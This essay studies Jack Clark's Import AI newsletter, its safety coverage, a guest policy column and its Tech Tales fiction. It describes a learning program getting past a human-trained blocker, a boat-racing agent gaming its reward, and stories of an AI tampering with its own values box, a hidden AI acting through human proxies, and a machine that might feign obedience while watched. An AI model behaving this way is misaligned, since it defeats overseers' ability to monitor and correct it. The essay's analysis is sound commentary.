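Clark defended safety research in Issue 29, in February 2017. Under the heading "AI needs its own disaster", he reported Stuart Russell's worry that it would take an accident on the scale of Chernobyl to make the world see the need for such research. He gave the replies of Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who thought the danger exaggerated, and added that he thought people got so "freaked out by the baleful implications" that they never looked at the research itself.

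His examples were modest. Some researchers were protecting systems against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a neural network. Others were working on how to keep a cleaning robot from causing damage. He also included logical induction, a MIRI project on how a machine should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved. He told readers to make up their own minds, pointed them to a list of 200 resources, and advertised an internship with MIRI and Russell's centre at Berkeley.

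Clark's main argument was that this work would improve the "stability and resilience of typical AI systems". This was a good answer to Ng and LeCun, because such improvements would make the research worthwhile even if no machine ever threatened humanity. But it didn't address Russell's question, since a method that makes today's robots more reliable may do nothing to control a machine that can outwit its makers.

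In Issue 52 (July 2017), Clark reported that the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, was giving the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms $2.4 million over four years for safety research. He asked why the sum was so small if the subject was so important, and answered that Yoshua Bengio and two other professors thought this was about as much as they could spend well. He compared this with Bill Gates's view that a donor can't enlarge a field just by giving it more money.

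The grant was $600,000 a year, far less than SenseTime's $410 million in the same issue. Clark didn't mention that Open Philanthropy had announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, his employer, that spring.

### A person who blocks bad moves

Issue 52 also had an item on a safety experiment by researchers at Oxford and Stanford. A program that learns by reinforcement has to make mistakes to find out that they are mistakes. This does no harm in a video game, but it would in a car or a hospital. In their paper, *Trial without Error*, the researchers put a person between the program and the game:

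1. The person watches the program play. When it is about to do something catastrophic, the person blocks the move and substitutes a safe one, and the program receives a penalty.
2. A computer records each situation, the move the program chose, and whether the person blocked it. The researchers use these records to train a second program, the blocker, to predict what the person would have blocked.
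3. Once the blocker is accurate enough, it replaces the person for the rest of the training.

"Catastrophic" here meant whatever the researchers had decided to forbid, which was moving the paddle to the very bottom of the screen in Pong and shooting through the barriers that protect the player in Space Invaders. According to Clark, an unsupervised program could make up to 10,000 such moves in each game, and the human overseers spent 4.5 hours watching the program and blocking these moves.

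Clark liked that the method worked with any reinforcement learning algorithm, and that a blocker trained alongside one program could protect another program in the same game. He suggested that researchers measure how much human time such systems need, and said he would like to see the technique "scaled up".

The researchers had already explained in the paper why it would not scale in its current form. The blocker has to learn from examples of catastrophes, so if they are rare, somebody has to watch for a very long time. If the blocker needs 1,000 examples and a catastrophe happens once in a million moves, the person must watch about a billion moves. At four moves a second, this would take nearly eight years without a break.

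The method also prevented every catastrophe only when they were simple to recognize. In harder cases, the learning program found situations that the blocker misjudged and took the actions it should have blocked. This matters more than the time the method takes, because a program that earns rewards by getting past its overseer will tend to find the overseer's mistakes. Clark mentioned neither result, though they were the parts of the paper most relevant to Russell's fears.

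Clark wrote cheerfully about most AI failures in these years. In Issue 52, he wrote that adversarial examples had "fairly frightening implications", such as a self-driving car reading a stop sign as an instruction to speed up. But his headline for the item was about Facebook's "ADVERSARIAL MINIONS", because the company's researchers had made a network detect a cartoon character in a street scene.

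In Issue 109 (August 2018), Clark described an experiment in which researchers pasted extra objects into photographs. Adding a keyboard to one part of a picture changed how Google's software read a sign in another part. Clark found this worrying and wrote that such systems fail in "brittle and sometimes rather stupid ways". He also enjoyed the researchers' solemn account of a hot dog that the software mistook for a sandwich and a doughnut.

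All this research assumed, to some extent, that lessons from current systems would carry over to much more powerful ones. In November 2018, *Import AI 119* included a summary, written by Matthew van der Merwe rather than Clark, of a discussion of that assumption by Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Krakovna compared the move to more powerful systems with the change from horse-drawn carts to cars. Roads designed to prevent collisions were useful for both, but arrangements for clearing manure were not, and nobody thinking about carts would have anticipated exhaust pollution. She wanted researchers to state what they were assuming about future systems and how likely it was to be true.

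### The guest column

Van der Merwe's column began in Issue 111, in September 2018, when Clark introduced him simply as a reader. It still appeared in December 2020, in Issue 226, but no longer every week. That October, for example, it ran in Issue 218 but not in 217 or 219.

Matthew van der Merwe has a master's degree in philosophy from Cambridge and once analysed cement companies for investors, according to his staff profile at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. He then worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied threats to human survival. He was there by September 2020, but Clark doesn't say in his introduction whether van der Merwe was already there in 2018.

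Van der Merwe's first item was about a research agenda by Allan Dafoe, who ran FHI's AI governance programme. Van der Merwe wrote more directly than Clark usually had. He said that advanced AI might change the world as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions had, that there was "a real likelihood" of this happening within our lifetimes, and that making sure it went well was a "seriously neglected" problem.

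The difference is clearest in their coverage of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, because they wrote about the talks in consecutive issues. In Issue 110, Clark joked that the only thing harder than dealing with such a weapon was getting 125 countries to agree about it. He quoted the chairman and offered no opinion on what the countries should do.

In Issue 111, van der Merwe reported that the US, Russia, Israel, Australia and South Korea had opposed any new measures, so the countries at the meeting had agreed only to talk again. He called the negotiations a "practice run" for agreements on more serious military uses of AI, and wanted governments to work out why they kept failing. By then it was clearer that the talks were not making progress, which may explain some of the change in tone.

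In Issue 129 (January 2019), van der Merwe covered an FHI survey of 2,000 Americans. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that machines would outperform people at almost all economically important tasks by 2028. This was much sooner than AI experts expected, though the forecast looks less naive in late 2026 than it did then. Respondents trusted the US military most, and Facebook least, to develop AI for the public good.

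The survey also found that 82% thought AI and robots should be carefully managed. Van der Merwe took this as a sign that fear of AI was not confined to elites. But the statement is very easy to agree with, and most people would probably say the same of railways or medicines without fearing a catastrophe from either. The figure shows that the public would tolerate regulation, but it is much weaker evidence of how many people feared a catastrophe.

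Van der Merwe was more careful in October 2020, when he covered a survey of about 150,000 people in 142 countries in Issue 218. In Latin America, 49% expected AI to be mostly harmful and 26% expected it to be mostly helpful. In China, 9% expected harm and 59% expected help. He pointed out that the question covered only the next 20 years, and he wanted to know whether people disagreed about the dangers or about how quickly AI would advance.

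### Present harms and distant ones

In Issue 133 (February 2019), van der Merwe summarized an article about a split among people who worried about AI. Some focused on existing problems, such as biased face recognition, and others on future ones, such as mass unemployment or a machine much more intelligent than people. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) thought the two groups had more in common than they realized. *Bridging concerns about AI*, a summary from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, calls the divide "a mistake".

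Their main reason is that early decisions are hard to reverse. Research that makes current systems more reliable may also help with later ones, and a government that learns to deal with local job losses will be better prepared for larger ones, while institutions can last even longer. In return, people who study the distant future can offer their experience of forecasting and planning under uncertainty.

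Van der Merwe gave the Partnership on AI as an example of a useful institution, and thought it might later help with greater challenges. In October 2020, in Issue 219, Clark reported that the human rights group Access Now had resigned from the Partnership after finding no sign that membership changed how companies behaved. Clark added that many of the companies treated the Partnership as an extension of their public relations. Van der Merwe's argument works only if the early institutions are effective, because an institution's bad habits can last as easily as its good ones.

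In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) said they thought the distinction between near-term and long-term problems was ambiguous and were concerned that it had become too prominent in how researchers set priorities. People who call a problem "long-term" may mean that it involves more advanced technology, has longer-lasting effects, is more speculative, or would be more extreme. These don't always go together. Police use of face recognition, for example, involves existing technology but could change a country's politics for decades. If they were right, even an attempt to bring the two camps together could reinforce the idea that they are separate.

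### Structural risk

A week later, in Issue 134, van der Merwe covered *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that analysts usually sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody uses it to do harm, and accidents, where a system does something its makers didn't intend. They thought this left out structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the situation in which people and governments make decisions.

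Their historical example was the European railway network before the First World War. Railways let governments move huge numbers of soldiers and weapons across the continent, and some historians think this helped cause the war and make it so large. Each country had a reason to move early, because if it waited while its neighbour loaded the trains, it risked facing an army at the border before its own was ready. The trains worked properly and the engineers who built them did not intend to start a war, so making railways safer or keeping them away from criminals would not have removed the danger.

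The same reasoning applies to nuclear weapons. A country with missiles hidden in submarines can retaliate even after a surprise attack, so its enemies have little to gain from attacking first. If AI made the submarines easier to find, the country might fear losing its missiles and be tempted to fire them early in a crisis. This could happen even if the AI worked perfectly and both governments wanted peace.

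Structural pressure can also make accidents more likely. A government that expects a rival to deploy a new weapon soon, for example, has less time to test its own. Van der Merwe concluded that policymakers should pay more attention to international agreements and shared norms, and involve more social scientists, who are used to studying such situations.

Van der Merwe described structural risk as a source of harm that fits neither of the usual categories, accidents and misuse. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post on a forum for effective altruists, disputes this use of the idea. It treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse, and concludes that asking what share of the danger is "structural" may make no sense. In the post's example, many people could set off an avalanche. Trying to stop every one of them will probably fail, and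 changing the conditions that make an avalanche possible may work better. But somebody still has to set it off, and that person may be careless or malicious.

This objection is convincing, but it doesn't change the practical advice. The railway example shows that governments should look at incentives as well as the immediate cause, whether or not incentives form a separate category.

The label "structural" can also obscure who is responsible. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still readily blame Boeing. To him, "structural" suggests that no particular person or organization was at fault. A company that releases a dangerous system because its rivals are about to do the same could call the problem structural, even though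 it is helping to create the pressure.

Issue 134 also carried Clark's brief notice about GPT-2, but neither he nor van der Merwe discussed there how the announcement might affect competition between laboratories.

### Whether Clark's own notes grew graver

The table compares the two writers in eight issues that carried the column. For each issue, it lists the most serious subject in the column and the closest subject in Clark's own items, excluding his fiction.

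| Issue | Date | Van der Merwe | Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | September 2018 | AI as important as the Industrial Revolution | Hiding malicious internet traffic |
| 112 | September 2018 | Google's plans for a censored search engine | Cheap drones that threaten warships |
| 119 | November 2018 | Whether safety research will apply to advanced AI | Faked photographs of faces |
| 129 | January 2019 | Machines that outperform people at most work | Errors by AI in medical treatment |
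| 133 | February 2019 | Safety problems from superintelligent AI | Deepfakes |
| 134 | February 2019 | AI and nuclear war | Fake audio |
| 140 | April 2019 | Who would control human-level AI at DeepMind | Surveillance and military drones |
| 218 | October 2020 | Whether the public expects AI to do harm | Surveillance during the pandemic |

Van der Merwe wrote about nuclear war, or about the control or dangers of far more advanced AI, in five of the eight issues (111, 119, 133, 134 and 140), while Clark did so in none. The sample is small, and it probably exaggerates how often van der Merwe raised these subjects, because several of the columns were chosen for covering them. It represents Clark's items more fairly, because they were not chosen for being mild.

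The graver material about loss of control came mostly from the guest. Clark became more serious about surveillance, faked media and military uses of AI, but in the issues examined here, his fullest non-fiction discussion of whether AI might threaten humanity is in Issue 29, from February 2017. He was more willing to imagine such threats in his short stories.

This was partly because Clark had less reason to write about FHI's research once somebody else was covering policy. He also edited the column, so he evidently wanted his readers to see these arguments. Having a guest make them may have suited him as a senior employee of OpenAI. Several of van der Merwe's most serious items came from work by Dafoe and his colleagues at FHI, so readers mostly got one institute's view of catastrophe.

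When Clark wrote about safety, he preferred practical cases. In Issue 129, he recommended a short guide to using reinforcement learning in medicine. The guide tells readers to ask whether the program had all the information doctors use, how much relevant data it really learned from, and whether it will behave as intended with new patients. Clark saw this as part of "normalizing certain ideas around AI safety" among researchers, and was glad to move from abstract discussion to questions people could use.

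By October 2020 he was reporting on work much closer to MIRI's old problem. Issue 216 led with a Google project on optimizers, the procedures that adjust a neural network's stored numbers during training. People normally design these by hand. Google's researchers trained a network to act as an optimizer, using more than a thousand practice tasks, and found that it could help train new optimizers like itself.

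Clark called this a potentially big deal and an example of an "AI flywheel", in which systems keep improving while people do less of the direct work. The optimizer was far from the machine MIRI had imagined, since people still designed the experiment and decided what to do with the result. Still, Clark didn't ask how people would check a long chain of such improvements. Two weeks later, van der Merwe's column carried OpenAI's advertisement for people to help "align" GPT-3, that is, make it do what its users want.

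### Plain speech in 2025

In his 2024 essay on GPT-2, Clark worried about basing laws on confident predictions. In *Import AI 405* the following March, Clark (2025) said he wanted to be "more forthright" about his belief that powerful AI would arrive soon, "likely during this Presidential Administration", which ends in January 2029. But he was uneasy about recommending policies that made sense only if he was right about the date. Until then he had tried to support measures that would be useful whether or not powerful AI arrived soon.

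He told Politico the same month that systems at least as capable intellectually as Nobel Prize winners would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Simon Willison wrote in a blog post about the interview that he tends to ignore such predictions from laboratories that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but that he took Clark more seriously because of the newsletter. Import AI had therefore become useful to Anthropic, even though Clark calls it a personal project.

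In April, Clark mocked how calmly companies discuss disaster. DeepMind had published a paper on the safety of human-level AI that covered the possibility of a system acting as an adversary. Clark imagined Ford announcing that its cars might one day decide to run over crowds of people, then adding that "this is a long-term research challenge" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In 2017 he had complained that people were too frightened to look at the research, but he now thought the researchers' way of talking hid how frightening the subject was.

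Later that spring, Clark published an essay in *Import AI 410* titled "Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult". (Eschatology is the study of the end of the world.) He wrote that many people go into AI policy because they literally believe that badly designed or badly managed AI could take all power away from humanity, or even kill everyone. Clark, who had spent years explaining AI to officials, thought such people often failed to see how strange they sounded to an official with a war and an economy to worry about.

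He was most direct in a speech at a Berkeley conference, which he published in the newsletter in October 2025 as "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He said he was deeply afraid, and he was especially worried that AI systems were beginning to help design their successors while becoming more aware of what they were. This worry was close to the problem behind the term he had made fun of in Issue 1.

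He also recalled an experiment he and Dario Amodei had described on OpenAI's blog in December 2016. A program playing a boat-racing game had learned to circle through the same targets, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more than finishing the race. Clark thought language models posed the same problem, because their makers still can't specify exactly what they want. He urged the public to demand information from AI companies about jobs, mental health and misbehaving systems.

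David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, responded that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was trying to shape the rules to suit itself. He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he thought was hurting startups. Ng had made a similar accusation in the lecture that Clark reported in Issue 29, describing an "evil AI hype circle" in which exaggerated fears attract money for research that produces more fear.

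Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing. A week later Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, gave a longer response. He pointed out that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

The exemption is a good reply to the complaint about startups, at least for that law, but it doesn't settle whether Clark was exaggerating the danger. The boat example is better evidence. He and Amodei used it to warn about badly specified rewards more than four years before Anthropic existed, so they can't have invented the worry to help the company. But their 2016 warning described a fault in a game-playing program, and by 2025 Clark was describing AI as a creature.

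## The short stories that closed each issue

In the short stories at the end of the newsletter, Clark imagined machines with minds of their own years before he told an audience in 2025 that AI was a creature. He could write about a frightened or disobedient AI in fiction without having to argue that one would ever exist.

### From "Crazy&Weird" to Tech Tales

Clark first called the slot "Crazy&Weird" and opened it to his readers. In December 2016, Issue 19 carried a story by Jack Galler in which a woman walks through a city in 2020, listening to music. Her phone photographs the street and her face, adds her heart rate, the rain and a tweet about her lunch, and composes a guitar piece for that moment, which she will never listen to again. Nothing goes wrong, but the phone predicts her taste so well that she can't remember when she last disliked a song.

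Clark soon renamed the slot Tech Tales, and in Issue 52, in July 2017, he ended the story with a list of "Technologies that inspired this story". It included automated theorem proving and Google's "arm farm", a group of robot arms that practised picking things up. By early 2019 the lists also included Raymond Chandler, sleep and the Bilderberg meetings. Clark wrote the lists in his own voice, so they are useful evidence of which real research he had in mind and, occasionally, what he thought about it.

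### A machine that builds fractals

The story in Issue 52 is set in 2040 at an undisclosed location, apparently in space. An assistant tells the overseer that their machine has built a pyramid with holes in it. The overseer watches the video and recognizes a Sierpinski triangle, a fractal in which each triangle is made of smaller triangles. A robot arm keeps stacking them.

The machine is extraordinarily creative but only wants to make fractals, and the overseer has to explain to the bosses why nobody can just tell it to make something profitable. Such machines are "too smart to take your orders" but too stupid to see that obeying would make their owners less likely to wipe their circuits and steer the facility into the sun. The overseer decides to give the machine a few more days.

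The story resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a machine ordered to make paperclips turns everything within reach into them. In *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler recorded in March 2025, Clark told the economist Tyler Cowen that he was writing a detailed simulator of a paperclip factory, partly for the comedy. People choose the goal in the thought experiment, but nobody in Clark's story asked for fractals, so clearer instructions would not have helped. The machine's makers had trained it in many simulators and still had not determined what it would want.

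The overseer also assumes that a smarter machine would behave in order to survive. It might, but only while its owners could destroy it. A machine that understood the threat could build whatever its owners wanted while they watched, and they would find it harder to work out its real goals than they do with a pile of fractals.

Clark did not state either idea elsewhere in Issue 52. The item on human overseers who block a program's worst moves was about mistakes the program made while learning a game the researchers had chosen. In another item, DeepMind's simulated agents competed to gather apples and could paralyse one another for 25 turns. An agent that lost apples this way learned to change its behaviour, so punishment worked on it, but punishment doesn't work on the machine in the story.

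In the nonfiction part of the issue, Clark wrote about machines that fail because they aren't good enough. He reported that a security robot had ended up in a fountain on its first day at work, and he passed on the opinion of François Chollet, a Google researcher, that deep learning was still very far from human-level AI.

### A ghost story for AIs

On 11 February 2019, Clark apologized that issue 133 was short. He had spent the previous few days in an OECD working group on AI principles, and then at a summit in Dubai on governing AI. He ended the issue with a ghost story that one AI tells another.

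The narrator explains that humans keep their self-control distributed throughout their minds, which sometimes makes them unpredictable, while AIs keep theirs in one box called "moral-value-alignment". The box always works, and the AIs must never touch it. One day a baby AI wishes the box open, and a thousand jewels inside begin to sing, horribly out of tune. Frightened, the AI climbs into the box to escape the noise and shuts the lid, becoming its own judge. More than 10,000 years later, by its own sense of time, it is still inside, humming the digits of pi.

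An engineer could inspect or repair a box like this without understanding the rest of the mind. But the AI can reach it too, and only a rule stops it from doing so. Safety researchers worry about a similar failure in programs that learn from rewards. If a program gains control of its own reward signal, it can give itself a perfect score whatever it does, and people can no longer use the score to judge whether it is behaving well.

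The baby AI in the story harms only itself. Clark's list of inspirations includes hope, meditation and "a kinder form of life", so he may have been thinking about conscience as much as danger.

The idea doesn't appear in the reporting in Issue 133. Clark's items covered computer chips, deepfakes and photographs of hotel rooms that might help police trace trafficking victims. In the guest column, van der Merwe mentioned the safety of superintelligent AI in half a sentence and reported Google's suggestion that products could carry a label certifying that they met agreed safety standards. Such a label would be of little use on a system that could later change the part inspectors had tested.

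### "Red Square AI"

Three weeks later, in Issue 136, Clark wrote a detective story. The narrator searches the internet for traces of hidden activity, and unnamed clients have asked for a report on a particular country. The title suggests Russia, but Clark never names the country.

In one story, unknown mathematicians are publishing remarkable results, and theorems are being proved faster than before. National cyber centres are also recording more zero-day attacks and more break-ins to systems whose encryption had seemed secure. The two clues are linked because much encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so anyone who had suddenly become much better at mathematics might also become better at breaking codes.

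The narrator comes to suspect that a single machine, spread over millions of computers, is responsible and is releasing its discoveries through human proxies. At the end, the narrator wonders whether the machine's movements are like those of a dog dreaming of running, or whether "the thing is waking up".

Clark suggests here that outsiders may first learn of a very powerful AI from its side effects, because whoever has it may keep it secret. Even then, they might not be able to tell whether a government was using the AI or the AI was using people.

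The closest parallel to the story in the issue's reporting is van der Merwe's item on the opening of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, with a $55 million grant. CSET planned to measure scientific and industrial progress in AI and to study how AI might affect cyber infrastructure. The detective in the story does roughly the same work, but van der Merwe did not suggest that anyone might be hiding a machine.

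Part of the story has since come closer to reality. In April 2026 Clark confirmed that Anthropic had briefed the Trump administration on Mythos, a model so capable in cybersecurity that the company was not releasing it to the public, according to an undated profile of Clark on the website YesPress. Clark discussed the model openly and argued that the government had to know about such systems, whereas in the story a detective had to find the system.

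### Comedy, romance and a weather forecast

Some of Clark's stories were not about dangerous machines. The ghost story and "Red Square AI" come from nine consecutive issues, 132 to 140, published between February and April 2019. Most of the other stories in those issues are lighter or stranger.

Clark's story in Issue 137 is a joke about work, with no warning about AI. It describes an online game, "Be The Boss", in which people of the future pretend to work in a 1990s office. The best player secretly gets to change the rules. One winner saves a fortune by making every chair an inch shorter, and another sends one email in twenty to the wrong person. The players find this more interesting than the people climbing mountains on Mars.

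"AGI Romance", in Issue 134, is the most hopeful of the nine. A man and a woman fall in love while building the first machine mind. She notices that it smiles when she smiles at him, and he thinks it is predicting what they will do next, but neither is worried. Clark published the story alongside his brief notice about GPT-2, after days of argument on Twitter, and listed "Calm" first among its inspirations.

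For Issue 135 he wrote only the contents page of an imaginary essay collection about the period when humans and machines merged. The essays cover subjects such as pop music, the private life of an AI newsreader, and "AI Safety Incidents in Beijing and Kyoto". The title of the last also mentions "Stag Race" dynamics, probably a play on the stag hunt in game theory. Hunters who work together can catch a stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will go after a hare on his own. Laboratories might similarly agree that they should all be careful, yet rush because they don't trust one another. Another title refers to unreported tensions behind the competition between the US and China.

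A week earlier, van der Merwe had argued in his column on structural risk that countries without ways to coordinate might sacrifice safety for performance. Clark may have taken the idea from that column. In this case, his story added only the suggestion that accidents would happen.

The reporting in Issue 135 mentioned a machine revolt, but as something other people feared. Researchers at Cambridge and the BBC had surveyed about 1,000 people in Britain on four hopes and four fears, including the fear that robot armies would eventually kill their owners. Clark concluded that if "we" misjudged the public mood, societies would probably adopt less AI and benefit less from it. He did not say whether he shared the fear of a revolt.

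"The Propaganda Weather Report", which Clark published in Issue 129 in January 2019, is about the misuse of AI. A forecaster announces that anti-capitalist content is moving in from 4chan and Reddit and will probably set off nationalist bots, while computer-generated advertisements for libertarian candidates continue. The forecaster advises the public to be very sceptical and to check the identity of any stranger who starts a conversation.

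Nothing else in Issue 129 was about propaganda, but Clark had been warning about it in his reporting since 2016, so he didn't need fiction to raise the subject. The story adds a resigned tone. People in it have stopped expecting anyone to prevent the fakes and plan around them, as they would around rain. Clark's list of inspirations includes the notion that media in this century is "fundamentally a 'bot' business", the closest these lists come to an opinion.

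### What the stories can prove

When Cowen asked about Geoffrey Hinton's view that AI systems are already conscious, Clark said he agonized about this, and that the stories were often "me grappling with this question". He feared that people would turn out to have been bystanders to "a great crime" against conscious machines.

He did not think the crime had begun. He compared experiments on AI with experiments on potatoes, and said the potatoes would at some point become monkeys. He thought AI systems at the time were conscious only in the way a tongue without a brain might be, because they reacted to the world in complicated ways but had no lasting memory and apparently no sense of self.

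This changes how some of the older stories read. The overseer in Issue 52 talks casually about destroying a creative machine because it won't make anything the company can sell. As a story about safety, it is about a machine that nobody can direct. If the machine is conscious, it is also about an owner who would kill it for being unprofitable. Reading it only as a warning about loss of control may miss half of what Clark had in mind. He was still writing about such questions in 2024, when he presented a story in Issue 388 as part of an official guide, dated 2030, to carrying out the "Sentience Accords".

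Clark's other comments on the stories explain little. YesPress quotes him as calling them "messages in a bottle" from a "semi-frightening AI lab", but gives no date or source. The biography on Clark's website lists writing the stories as a hobby, along with hiking and talking to language models.

The main reason to take the fiction seriously is Clark's job. In 2017 he ran OpenAI's communications. If he had written in a report that the company's future products might refuse orders, journalists would have asked whether this was OpenAI's position. He could raise the same possibility in a story set in 2040 without anyone asking that. In the week of the ghost story he had been discussing AI principles with officials, who probably would not have known how to respond if he had brought up a baby AI trapped in its own conscience.

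But the job can't be the whole explanation. The newsletter allowed such subjects, since Van der Merwe's column covered them, and Clark cited a question he couldn't answer, rather than a restriction at work, when he gave Cowen his reason.

The main objection is that a story doesn't commit its author to any claim. "Red Square AI" will not have been wrong if no machine is ever found hiding behind a series of proofs. A detective story also needs something sinister to detect, whatever its author thinks is likely. In *Dead Man's Switch*, a story written in homage to Clark's "microfictions", Sloan (2025) praised them as a "fun and fertile genre", as one would praise fiction rather than forecasts.

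Two issues from March 2019 show how much Clark's fiction could differ from his opinions. In Issue 138, a global AI turns most of the world's cameras on one subject each day, and millions of people try to work out why. One morning, every camera starts following the narrator. The next week, in his reporting, Clark described a video of passengers in China checking in for flights by face recognition. He had seen many people on Twitter say that the technology made them deeply uncomfortable and that they hated it. He wrote that he had "a slightly different opinion", which someone who had read only the story would not have guessed, and asked anyone who felt strongly to explain why.

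The stories are therefore better evidence of what Clark was thinking about than of what he believed. The ghost story shows that by February 2019 he had considered that an AI might interfere with its own values, a possibility he did not discuss in that issue's reporting. It can't show how likely he thought this was.

Clark later said some of these things in his own voice. In his 2025 speech, The Decoder reported, he compared AI companies to a factory where a hammer comes off the line one day and says, "I am a hammer, how interesting!" He could have used that as a Tech Tale in 2017, but now he was describing his industry. This doesn't prove that he had believed it all along, because AI had improved enormously in between, and he told Cowen that he had consistently underestimated its progress.
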